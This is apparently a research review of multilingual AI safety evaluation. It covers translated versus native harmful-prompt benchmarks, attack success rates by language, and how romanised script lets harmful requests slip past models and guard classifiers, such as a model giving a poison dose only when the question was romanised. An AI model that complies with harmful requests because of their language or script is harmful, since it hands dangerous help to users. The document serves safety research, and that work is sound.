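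Creo's average toxicity scores, a rough substitute for flag rates, were 0.4 times the English level in Spanish and 0.1 times in Greek. Omni-moderation's results on MultiJail suggest that its recall outside English is about 0.7 times its recall in English. Dividing by 0.7 to correct for this raises Spanish to about 0.6 and Greek to about 0.14, so both would still contain less harm than English. For harm to be as common in Greek as in English, the classifier's recall in Greek would have to be only a tenth of its recall in English. The older OpenAI models may have been that weak in some languages, but there is no published evidence that Greek was one of them.

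### Whether some users really ask for less

Part of the difference in flag rates may be real, because people use chatbots for different things in different languages. Tamkin and colleagues found that economics, social issues and anime came up more often in non-English conversations with Claude than in English ones, and that Japanese and Chinese users were more likely to discuss elder care.

Human labels from social media also differ by language. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, with three people reading each tweet. Among 45,000 tweets per language, they found 84 hateful ones in Indonesian, 114 in English and 314 in French. These aren't exact rates, because a third of each sample overrepresented popular tweets, but every language was sampled the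 same way. Assuming equal harm in every language is therefore a poor default. English had one of the lowest counts here, but it shares the highest score in Creo's comparison of chatbot messages.

The study by Tonneau and colleagues is a good model for checking the chat logs because its annotators read random tweets, not only those that a classifier had flagged. The researchers then tested classifiers against the annotators' labels. The classifiers performed particularly poorly in non-European languages, but they also did worse in English than in several other European languages.

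Native speakers would need to read random samples of WildChat's flagged and unflagged messages in each language, using one written definition of harm. In the invented example, 3.1% of unflagged messages in language A and 1.1% in English are harmful, so annotators who read 1,000 from each language would find about 31 and 11. If the number of correct flags is known, those counts would put recall at roughly 32–48% in language A and 69–88% in English, which is precise enough to show that recall differs between the two.

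If speakers of a language ask for harmful content less often than English speakers do, annotators should find little harm in its unflagged messages, and the classifier's recall should be about as high as in English. If the classifier is undercounting harm, annotators should find many harmful messages that it didn't flag. Both explanations could hold for the same language, and correcting for recall would then narrow the gap with English but not close it.

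Native speakers of different languages may also differ in what they consider harmful. In the tweet study, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the French HateCheck annotators called more than half of the harmless sentences hateful. Bilingual annotators could label a shared set of messages in both languages to show whether the standards match. The samples should include no more than a few messages per user, so that heavy users don't dominate them.

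WildChat has roughly 350,000 turns in Chinese and 300,000 in Russian, more than enough for samples of this size. The researchers would need access to the full log because the standard public version leaves out flagged conversations.

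## Whether translated test prompts can stand in for real ones

Translated prompts can show that a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in English, but they are a poor guide to the size of that gap for real messages. Although a decent translation usually stays harmful, it also keeps the topics and references of the English original and usually uses tidy, standard spelling. Current evidence doesn't show whether the gap would be larger or smaller for real messages.

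"Safety gap" can refer to three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- The gap on translated prompts compares a model's failures on English test prompts with its failures on translations of the same prompts.
- The gap on native test prompts uses prompts that speakers of a language wrote for a test, without an English original.
- The gap on log prompts uses harmful messages that users typed to a chatbot for their own purposes.

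### Why researchers translate

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and found that translation from English was the main way of producing data. Only two of the 37 are pure translations, eight contain only native text, and 25 are hybrids, some of them mostly translated. It can be hard to tell how native a benchmark is. When a second rater scored a sample of 12, chance-corrected agreement between the two raters on this question was only 0.21, and they then tightened their definitions.

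Machine-translated test prompts are quick and inexpensive to produce. Gaikwad ran a test on a consumer computer in about two hours, using 100 harmful requests in English and machine translations into five other languages. By contrast, Mustafa and Wu report that a hate speech dataset in 15 African languages needed more than 20 institutions. For RTP-LX, professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt toxic text into 28 languages. Language models can't easily replace these people because the models often refuse to write harmful prompts.

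Translation also gives researchers the same prompts in every language, so a difference in failure rates can't come from a difference in topics. Prompts written separately in each language can differ in topic and vary widely in difficulty. In one comparison that Mustafa and Wu cite, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53% of the time on a Chinese test set called FLAMES, but 1.6% and 3.1% of the time on two simpler Chinese sets. That difference is larger than most reported gaps between languages.

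Researchers still rely on translation in late 2026. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Claude Opus to translate 199 harmful English prompts into five Indian languages, with software scoring every translation and native speakers checking a small sample. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used Google Translate and had people proofread 100 prompts, with about 97% agreement that the translations were sound. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) translated two English prompt sets into five Indian languages and found that attack success rose sharply for adversarially worded prompts but more moderately for everyday harms. They call translated benchmarks a necessary but insufficient first step.

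### What translation changes

A translated test set covers only the harms that its English-language writers thought of. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) therefore starts from each country's own institutions, platforms and laws, with 25 harm subcategories per country. The Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety has seven categories that the usual Western lists lack, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. Changing the local details in a prompt doesn't add such missing categories. For example, another dataset in Mustafa and Wu's review replaced American Social Security numbers with Indian Aadhaar numbers but kept the Western list of harms.

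Translation also tends to produce formal, standard language. IndoSafety found that models which seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in three regional languages. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in the review, 18 do not account for dialect or code-switching.

Translation can change the harmful content of a test prompt. SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test set, switched to Baidu Translate after ChatGPT sometimes refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered the unsafe answers.

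These losses could make a translated prompt easier or harder to refuse. Without slang, a harmful request may be more obvious to the model. But *Minionese* (2026) lists translationese, the slightly unnatural style of translated text, among the changes that can make a model comply with a request it refuses in English. If so, some of the gap on translated prompts comes from the translation style and wouldn't appear with prompts written by native speakers.

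Careful editing can remove many translation errors. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) built *LinguaSafe*, a set of 45,000 entries in 12 languages, from translated, adapted and native text. To adapt an English prompt, they first translated it with Google Translate or a language model. A model then checked whether the result kept the harmful intent and suited the local culture, and rewrote it if it scored too low. Finally, people reviewed the text. In manually inspected samples, the error rate in Bengali fell from 71% for plain machine translation to 12%, and in Malay from 36% to 3%. The 71% error rate is a far worse result than the 97% agreement in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, presumably in part because the two teams had different standards for an acceptable translation.

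### How PolyGuardMix combines translated and natural prompts

Kumar and colleagues used both kinds of data to train PolyGuard. Their training set, PolyGuardMix, has 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, and they built it in five steps:

1. They started from WildGuardMix, an English dataset of single requests to chatbots and the answers, some natural and some synthetic.
2. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each assigned harm categories to the English samples. A larger Llama model settled disagreements, with help from the dataset's existing safe or harmful labels.
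3. Two open translation models put the samples into the other languages. One handled the nine languages it supported and the other handled the rest. Long texts went through in pieces, which software then joined together.
4. Each translation received the label of its English original. This produced 1.47 million samples.
5. They added 0.43 million natural samples from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. GPT-4o labelled these alone because Llama Guard 3 performed poorly on multilingual text.

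The matching test set, PolyGuardPrompts, has 29,000 samples and contains only translated material. GPT-4o translated each text, looked for errors and revised its translation. The set is still used as a benchmark. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) trained a multilingual guard on PolyGuardMix and scored it on PolyGuardPrompts.

Copying labels is safe only if translation preserves the harm. To check this, Kumar and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 samples per language. The translations averaged 81 out of 100. The majority's safety label for a translation nearly always matched its label for the English, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.94. The raters agreed with one another much less, at 0.46. Translation therefore affected the labels far less than differences between raters did. But the same three people judged both versions of a sample, which probably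 encouraged them to give both the same label.

### Different topics in natural and translated data

In PolyGuardMix, sex crimes and other sexual content are the most common categories in the natural samples, while non-violent crimes and hate are the most common in the part translated from WildGuardMix. A model's safety gap can vary by topic, so the choice of topics can change the overall gap even if every translation is perfect.

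For example, suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of sexual requests in English and 4% in Hindi, and to 10% of requests about crime in English and 30% in Hindi. The gaps are 2 and 20 percentage points. If 10% of a test set is sexual and the rest is about crime, the overall gap is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2 points

If the proportions are reversed, as they might be in a chat log, it is

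0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points

These rates are invented, and a model with weak protection against sexual requests in Hindi would show the opposite pattern. Researchers can correct for topic mix by reporting the gap for each topic and weighting each topic by how often it occurs in a log.

Kumar and colleagues also trained each of three base models on translated data only, natural data only, and both. The table shows the results on PolyGuardPrompts and two groups of outside tests. The first two columns of scores are F1 and the last is recall, all out of 100.

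| Base model | Training data | PolyGuardPrompts | Outside multilingual tests | Outside toxic and unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Translated | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| | Natural | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
| | Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |
| Ministral 8B | Translated | 84.32 | 73.86 | 77.07 |
| | Natural | 63.11 | 75.35 | 85.76 |
| | Both | 83.44 | 73.87 | 77.29 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Translated | 82.22 | 69.99 | 74.84 |
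| | Natural | 59.40 | 65.08 | 72.21 |
| | Both | 80.06 | 70.35 | 78.82 |

Guards trained only on natural data scored 20 to 23 points lower on PolyGuardPrompts than those trained on translations. On the outside tests, the two larger models did at least as well when trained on natural data as on translations, but the smallest did worse.

PolyGuardPrompts comes from the same source as the translated training data, so guards trained on translations have an advantage on it. The large drop on this test therefore doesn't mean that natural data produces bad guards. A guard's score on PolyGuardPrompts is also weak evidence of how well it would do on real messages.

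The outside results also don't show that natural data is best for real messages, because most of the outside multilingual tests, including MultiJail and XSafety, are translations too. Guards trained on natural data didn't struggle on these tests, so their trouble with PolyGuardPrompts more likely comes from its content and labels than from its translated wording. The natural training set was also less than a third as large as the translated one, and each score comes from a single run. The last column doesn't count false alarms, so Ministral's gain of almost nine points could partly come from flagging more text of every kind.

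ToxicChat is the outside test closest to what people type to chatbots, and adding natural data to the translated data improved both larger models' results most on this test. But ToxicChat and part of LMSYS-Chat-1M come from the Vicuna demo, so the training data may have contained similar messages or even some of the same ones.

### Natural web text against translated text

In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared how well natural and translated text elicit toxic language from models. They collected 425,000 prompts in 17 languages by searching more than 100 million web documents. Each prompt is the first half of a document. A model continues the text, and Perspective scores the continuation for toxicity.

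The web prompts led to more toxic continuations than RTP-LX, which consists mainly of human translations of English prompts. Translation is only one of several possible causes, because the web prompts also differ in content and are much longer, at about 400 tokens (words or parts of words). Jain and colleagues think the length probably explains part of the difference. Ning and colleagues cite the result as evidence that translated data elicits much less toxicity than native data, but the comparison can't establish that.

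The web collection also includes translated prompts. One of its sources had removed pages containing words from a list of obscenities, which left too little toxic text in nine of the languages, so Jain and colleagues added about 70,000 machine translations. These make up 17% of the collection but nearly a third of the prompts in those nine languages, and all come from the toxic end of the scale. The toxicity scores of the originals and the translations had a correlation of 0.73, so translation preserved much of the toxicity but not all of it.

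Jain and colleagues took their "naturally occurring" prompts from web text, not chatbot conversations, and they warn that web text may not represent how people use a chatbot. They also tested messages from WildChat, which drew less toxic responses than the web text did. Because most WildChat messages were in English, they machine-translated a sample of them into the other languages. The result therefore applies to translated English messages, not to what WildChat's Russian or Chinese users wrote.

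### Bad translations and extreme gaps

Native speakers translated MultiJail, so it should be a relatively good translated test. Zhang and colleagues had one native speaker per language rate its 315 Chinese, 315 Thai and 315 Bengali translations from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). Of the 945 translations, 40 scored 1 or 2 and another 66 had noticeable problems, so about 11% were flawed.

Zhang and colleagues compared these ratings with τ, the term in their formula for the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language. It averaged 0.58 for translations rated 1 or 2 and 0.13 for those rated 4 or 5. Six of the 50 prompts with the most extreme τ were severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, a request about drugging somebody's drink had become a request about stealing it.

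Overall, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. A very poor translation can have a large effect individually, but such translations make up only 4% of the set, so they have little effect on the average. Anyone who studies the most extreme failures, or trains a model on them, should check the translations first, but fixing them would probably not change a model's average score much.

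Even an accurate translation can change the request. The native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had perfect ratings but extreme τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned American racial slurs or the FBI. In five cases, the speaker thought the prompt had become less threatening, less specific, or more or less formal in their culture. Thirty prompts are too few to show how much of the gap such mismatches cause.

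Prompts first written in English might also work better in English than in translation. Of the 61 model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, 22 failed most often in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones, and misunderstood prompts accounted for very little of the difference. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the prompts' English origin explains the higher failure rates in English, partly because they found a similar pattern on XSafety, whose makers used Google Translate. But XSafety also started from English prompts, so that result alone can't rule out the explanation.

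### English, translated and localised versions of one request

*How I Aligned Your Model* compares translation with localisation more directly. A language model replaced the words that made an English prompt harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance, leaving a harmless template that the model could translate without refusing. The model then filled the blanks in the target language, either with generic harmful terms or with real local groups, events and institutions. Other models checked the results.

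Native or fluent speakers rated samples in 11 languages at 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.5 for cultural fit, though each language had only one or two raters. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels.

The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for seven open models. The HarmBench columns use 200 direct requests from a standard English test set, in 60 languages. The WildGuardMix columns use 500 prompts in 44 languages.

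| Model | HarmBench: English | HarmBench: translated | HarmBench: localised | WildGuardMix: English | WildGuardMix: translated | WildGuardMix: localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
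| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 9.3 |

Gemma, Olmo and both Apertus models failed 2.4 to 4.4 times as often on translated WildGuardMix prompts as on the English originals. But on HarmBench, translation lowered Gemma's failure rate. Llama failed most often in English on both WildGuardMix and HarmBench, while Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS hardly failed in any language. A single multiplier for "non-English" prompts would therefore be misleading.

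Translation may not account for the whole increase. The English figures are for the original prompts, whereas the translated versions also include new harmful terms and paraphrases. On WildGuardMix, the paraphrased templates succeeded against every model more often than the main translated template did. A comparison with English prompts rewritten in the same way would be fairer.

Localising the prompts lowered attack success for most of the models. This counts against Gaikwad's view that the 9.3% rate of unsafe answers in a smaller test is a lower bound. In that test, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 machine-translated prompts and none of 75 English ones. Gaikwad cites a study in which English-centred guards did much worse on prompts fully adapted to African languages, but that study measured how well guards detect harm, and a chatbot may still refuse a request that a guard would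 miss. The template results suggest that adding local references doesn't reliably make chatbots fail more often. They are weaker evidence about slang or informal spelling, which the templates were not designed to reproduce.

Localised prompts reveal different failures. When only the inserted terms changed and the rest of the wording stayed fixed, harmful requests succeeded about equally often with generic and local terms. But of the requests that succeeded with at least one kind of term, only 40% to 45% succeeded with both. A translated test could therefore give roughly the right failure rate and still miss many of the requests that work in a given country.

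### Evidence from native test prompts and chat logs

Mustafa and Wu conclude that native benchmarks consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss, citing LinguaSafe and IndoSafety. LinguaSafe is weak support because Ning and colleagues don't report their main results separately for native and translated text. IndoSafety is better evidence that informal language matters, but it covers only one country.

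"Native" also has several meanings. For the Arabic set AraSafe, 110 speakers from eight countries, about two thirds of them from Egypt, contributed 12,000 prompts. LinguaSafe's native text comes from forums, social media and other online sources, which Ning and colleagues searched for harmful content using Llama Guard 3 and another guard model. Llama Guard 3 caught only about 12% of the toxic tweets in a Thai collection that Kumar and colleagues tested, so this step probably left out much of the harmful native text that existing guards miss. Neither kind of text shows what people ask chatbots for in ordinary use.

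There is very little evidence on prompts from real chat logs. Kumar and colleagues trained their guard models on chat logs but tested them on translations, and Jain and colleagues translated the WildChat messages they used. ToxicChat contains real traffic, but only in English. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, just one reports validation in a working product. None of these studies compares how often a chatbot gives harmful answers to real requests in English and in another language.

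The logs contain suitable requests in Russian, but no matching English versions to compare them with. Researchers could create these by translating the Russian requests into English, the reverse of the usual direction. If translationese, the unnatural wording of translated text, makes models more likely to comply, then translating English requests into Russian would overstate how much more often models comply in Russian, and translating Russian requests into English would understate it. Researchers could get an estimate from each direction by starting with real requests in both languages, and the effect of language alone would probably lie between the two.

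## Harmful requests in romanised script

Most published tests find that models do worse on romanised text than on the same language in its usual script. The main test on harmful requests, which was in Bengali, had similar results, but it used prompts romanised by software. Nobody appears to have tested chatbots on a large set of harmful requests that people typed in Latin letters themselves.

### Romanised typing in two health services

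Khullar and colleagues sampled 3,153 messages from about 133,000 WhatsApp conversations with the Indian maternal-health organisation, and 56% of these messages were romanised.

| Language | Messages in the sample | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 860 | 82% |
| Telugu | 523 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 356 | 64% |
| Kannada | 463 | 45% |
| Nepali | 212 | 41% |
| Marathi | 418 | 39% |

The other 321 messages were in English. Khullar and colleagues report the Hindi share as 83%, but their counts (702 of 860) give 82%. They chose the sample to cover every language, so the 56% depends partly on how many messages they took from each and may not be the share for the whole service.

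Nepali speakers using a chatbot in Nepal also mostly typed their Nepali queries in Latin letters, although the chatbot mostly replied in Devanagari. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries in Nepali* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) covers questions that 9,035 people asked this GPT-3.5-based chatbot between October 2023 and February 2024. About 84% of the queries were in Nepali. Field workers ran the sessions as workshops and told people to write in Nepali, so people at home might have used more English. But the instructions allowed either script, so they don't explain the preference for Latin letters.

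Romanised typing is older than chatbots. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of social media in which 93% of posts by native Hindi speakers were in Latin letters. It is less clear how common romanised typing is on general chatbots, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could not reliably identify it in the Indian ChatGPT conversations they collected.

### Variable spelling and tokens

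Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary consists of strings that were common in the text used to build it, so a common English word is usually a single token, while the tokenizer splits a rare string into several.

Romanised words have many spellings, and a tokenizer can split each one differently. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) lists four spellings that people have used for the Hindi word for "complete". The splits below are invented examples for a tokenizer whose vocabulary contains the pieces shown.

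| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| sampoorn | sam + poor + n |
| samporan | sam + por + an |
| sampuran | sam + pur + an |
| sumpoorn | sum + poor + n |

No token occurs in all four versions, and two of the tokens are English words with unrelated meanings. The model has to learn from examples that all four sequences mean the same thing. In Devanagari, most writers use a standard spelling, so the tokens are usually the same.

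Some words have many more than four spellings. *Analysing Emergent Users' Text Messages Data and Exploring its Benefits* (2018) found that most words in a collection of Roman Urdu text messages had two spellings and some had as many as 20. Different words can also share a spelling. In Roman Urdu, "bahar" can mean "outside" or "spring", and the word for "limit" is spelled like the English word "had", as *A Clustering Framework for Lexical Normalization of Roman Urdu* (2020) points out.

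Romanised text does not always need more tokens than native script. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared the two using 10,000 Wikipedia strings per language that native speakers had romanised. Romanised Hindi needed 0.40 times as many tokens as Devanagari with GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.08 times as many with GPT-4o's, and 1.76 times as many with that of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, romanised Telugu and Kannada needed slightly fewer tokens than native script, and romanised Punjabi needed 30% fewer. GPT-4o still did worse on romanised messages in the maternal-health study, so longer token sequences can't be the main reason for the gap.

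A shortage of romanised training text is a more likely explanation. Benton and colleagues counted 1.2 million romanised Hindi sentences in the cleaned version of MADLAD-400, a large collection of web text, but only 12,000 in Bengali and none in Marathi or Punjabi. Developers usually discard web pages whose language their software can't identify with confidence, which removes much of the romanised text. They later train new language identifiers on such collections, so those identifiers also have little romanised text to learn from.

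The difficulty also occurs outside South Asia. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares models with different tokenizers, includes Chinese questions typed in Latin letters without tone marks. Performance fell by 60% on average relative to ordinary Chinese, compared with 11% for questions in traditional instead of simplified characters.

### What romanisation did to medical triage

Khullar and colleagues had people label each WhatsApp message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell. Annotators who independently labelled 200 of the messages agreed on 87.5% of them. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled the same messages using written rules and a list of emergency symptoms. The main score is weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels, weighted by the number of messages with each label.

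Every model had its lowest weighted F1 on romanised messages. The five best models lost between 1 and 8 points relative to native script, and the largest gap for a single language was 24 points, in Nepali. The table shows how the errors were distributed, averaged over four of the best models. Each figure is a percentage of the messages that truly belonged in that category.

| True label | Model's label | English | Native script | Romanised |
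|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1 | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Emergency | Too vague | 15.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 77.3 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-emergency | Too vague | 20.2 | 12.8 | 25.2 |

The models recognised emergencies almost as often in romanised messages as in native script, and they dismissed fewer of them as non-emergencies. Most of the drop in weighted F1 came from routine questions that the models called too vague, which makes the drop less alarming than it looks, though the service is still worse. Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors. This estimate applies the 56% share to all 41 million people whom the organisation's programmes have reached since 2014, and so assumes that each of them would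 send a message to a language model.

People who type in Latin letters may also ask different questions. To control for this, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 English medical prompts into both scripts of all six languages. Five models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions.

The researchers then tested whether models fail to understand romanised text or understand it but still mislabel it. Qwen3-32B, an open model, wrote out its reasoning for each of the translated prompts, and GPT-5.1 judged whether that reasoning showed adequate understanding of the message. They left out the hardest prompts and kept only the pairs in which Qwen had understood both versions. On these 1,527 pairs, weighted F1 was 74.8 for native script, 70.9 for romanised text and 74.7 for English, so language alone made almost no difference once the model understood the message.

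The remaining gap varied widely by language. Romanised Kannada scored 11.2 points below native script, Marathi 8.9 points below and Hindi only 2.0, while romanised Punjabi scored slightly higher than native script. Some of the gap may also come from misunderstandings that GPT-5.1 missed, since it agreed with human judges on about 86% of a small sample. These results come from one model, so they only suggest that a model can understand a romanised message and still handle it worse.

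When GPT-4o first rewrote the real romanised messages in native script, its weighted F1 rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and a larger Qwen model's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. But a prompt that made GPT-4o convert every message and reason about it before answering lowered the share of romanised emergencies it caught from 64% to 52%. Using this prompt only for messages that GPT-4o had first called too vague raised the share to 69%. A safety filter that converts all romanised text could similarly miss more harmful requests, so its developers would need to check recall as well as the overall score.

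Models may also have trouble writing romanised text. Sharma, Khadka and colleagues reran 100 of the Nepali health queries on GPT-4, and 21 of the answers were inaccurate. In 17 of these, GPT-4 had answered a romanised query in romanised Nepali. It did better when it answered romanised queries in Devanagari, although the researchers don't report how many romanised queries it answered in each script.

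### BanglaShield's harmful requests in two scripts

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise harmful requests in Bengali when only the written form changes. The researchers took most of their 10,245 prompts from five existing safety datasets, including MultiJail, XSafety and LinguaSafe, and collected no new messages from users. Many of the reused prompts are translated or adapted from English. Because these datasets contain few harmless requests, the researchers also used fixed templates to turn negative product reviews into customer-support questions.

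The researchers used rules based on each dataset's own categories to sort the prompts into safe, offensive, harmful and severe. An offensive prompt is insulting or discriminatory but does not ask for harmful help. They then romanised every prompt with a translation model, and nobody checked the results by hand. They also made a version that mixes Bengali with other languages.

Six general language models labelled 2,049 test prompts, of which 1,351 were unsafe (any label except safe). These models also answered the unsafe prompts, while three guard models only classified prompts. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns cover only harmful and severe requests.

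| System | Unsafe prompts labelled safe: Bengali script | Unsafe prompts labelled safe: romanised | Harmful requests answered: Bengali script | Harmful requests answered: romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 49.1 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 60.7 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 87.8 | 32.0 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 61.2 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 54.4 | 24.3 | 29.6 |
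| TigerLLM | 47.6 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 21.9 |
| Average of the six | 47.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 34.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 51.8 | – | – |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 60.4 | – | – |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 62.9 | – | – |

On average, the six models labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bengali script and 63.4% in Latin letters. Excluding Command A+ narrows the gap, with averages of 46.6% and 58.6%. Gemma's rate was nearly the same in both scripts, so a large gap is not inevitable.

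PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts after romanisation. PolyGuard's recall on severe requests fell from 84% to 56%, so the extra misses were not limited to insults. Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the safe prompts in Latin letters, compared with 1% in Bengali script, so its apparent improvement at catching unsafe prompts probably came from being more likely to flag romanised text in general.

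The models' answers were more mixed. Four of the six gave harmful answers 3 to 9 percentage points more often after romanisation. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, refused to say how much poison would kill a fox in a garden when the question was in Bengali script, but gave a quantity when it was romanised. Command A+ and TigerLLM gave far fewer harmful answers, so the average barely moved. These two models also gave many fewer useful answers to the prompts that were merely offensive, and Kabir and colleagues suspect that they did not understand the romanised text. *IndicJR* (2026) also found that romanised prompts often lowered attack success in South Asian languages when models had to answer in a fixed format.

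These figures for answers are less reliable than those for labels. Two language models judged whether each answer complied with the request, and they agreed only 48% of the time. A third model settled the disagreements. Language models can also be poor judges of romanised writing. In *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026), a model scored the quality of 72 romanised answers in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, and its scores differed from native speakers' by an average of about 4 points out of 12. That study measured writing quality, but a model that misreads romanised text could also misjudge whether an answer is harmful.

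Kabir and colleagues then trained a small classifier, also called BanglaShield, on thousands of these prompts in all three written forms. They scored it by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four labels. It reached 87.8 out of 100 in Bengali script and 84.4 on romanised prompts, where the best general model scored 41.6. It labelled only 0.4% of unsafe romanised prompts as safe. Training only on Bengali script carried over poorly to romanised prompts, on which that version scored 39.4.

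The comparison favours the classifier, because it had learned how the source datasets' categories map onto the four labels, whereas the general models received only the names of the labels. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 came from the product-review templates, so the classifier could do well by recognising the templates. Its scores don't measure how often it would flag ordinary romanised messages by mistake.

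It also learned from prompts that the same software had romanised. Benton and colleagues report the effect of this in a related task, language identification. An identifier trained on machine-romanised text was right 96.0% of the time on similar text, but only 80.4% on text that people had romanised. People spelled the same word in different ways, which the software never did.

Machine romanisation could make the test easier or harder for models that were not trained on these prompts. It could be easier because the software avoids most of the inconsistency of human spelling. It could be harder because the software respells English words. In the examples Kabir and colleagues print, "cancer" becomes "Kansar" and "drone" becomes "Dron". Many Bengali speakers would probably keep the English spelling, which would give a model a clearer clue to the meaning.

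### More consistent labels in Roman Urdu

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with BanglaShield. Five models labelled posts from five Urdu datasets as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English and labelled its own translations. Depending on the model, 16% to 32% of posts received a different label after translation. Between 2% and 10% were labelled harmful in English but normal in Urdu.

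For every model, the labels changed least on the two datasets in Latin letters, one with 835 posts in Roman Urdu and the other with 989 posts that mix Roman Urdu with English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only one dataset of each kind. The posts also differ from those in the three Urdu-script datasets, so script is not the only thing that varies.

The two studies' findings may be compatible because they measure different things. If a model misunderstands a hateful post in Roman Urdu, it will probably mistranslate it too, and then label both the original and the translation as normal. *Unseen Harm* would count this as a stable label, even though it is wrong, while BanglaShield would count it as a missed harm.

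The spelling in the Roman Urdu dataset may also be unusually regular. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite a paper called *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu* for the dataset. A 2021 paper with that title describes standardising the tweets, for example by changing "mai" ("I") to "main". If the released dataset contains the standardised tweets, it leaves out much of what makes romanised text difficult.

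Models may also really be better at Roman Urdu than at romanised Bengali. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar, and the difference in script disappears when people type both in Latin letters, so a model can learn about Roman Urdu from the much larger supply of romanised Hindi. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the test by Sabadin and colleagues, guard models did little better than chance on hateful sentences in romanised Hindi. However, those sentences contained no slurs or open insults, which might be easier to recognise in any script.

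To separate these explanations, researchers could take posts in Urdu script that native speakers have labelled and ask several people to type each one in Latin letters as they normally would. If models matched the human labels equally well in both scripts, romanisation would not be the problem in Urdu. The same test in Bengali would show whether the languages really differ.

### How to count romanised harmful requests

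Nobody appears to have published a count of romanised harmful requests in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. Researchers can't get one from the language tags, so they would have to search every message in Latin letters in the full log, whatever its tag.

Researchers could start with a language identifier trained on romanised text. *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (2023) introduced one for Indian languages because existing tools had almost no support for them in Latin letters. Benton and colleagues later raised the average F1 on its test from 74.7% to 88.2%, mostly by training on machine-romanised text with varied spellings. The test measures how well a tool tells 20 romanised languages apart, but in a chat log the tool must also separate them from English. If it wrongly selected 1% of WildChat's 1.4 million English turns, it would produce 14,000 false candidates.

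Native speakers would therefore have to read a random sample of the selected messages and another of the rest. They should also decide which requests are harmful, because moderation labels are unreliable on romanised text. The estimate is then

harmful romanised requests = N₁ × h₁ ÷ n₁ + N₂ × h₂ ÷ n₂

where N₁ is the number of messages that the identifier selected, n₁ is the number of these that people read, and h₁ is the number of harmful romanised requests they found. N₂, n₂ and h₂ are the same figures for the messages it did not select.

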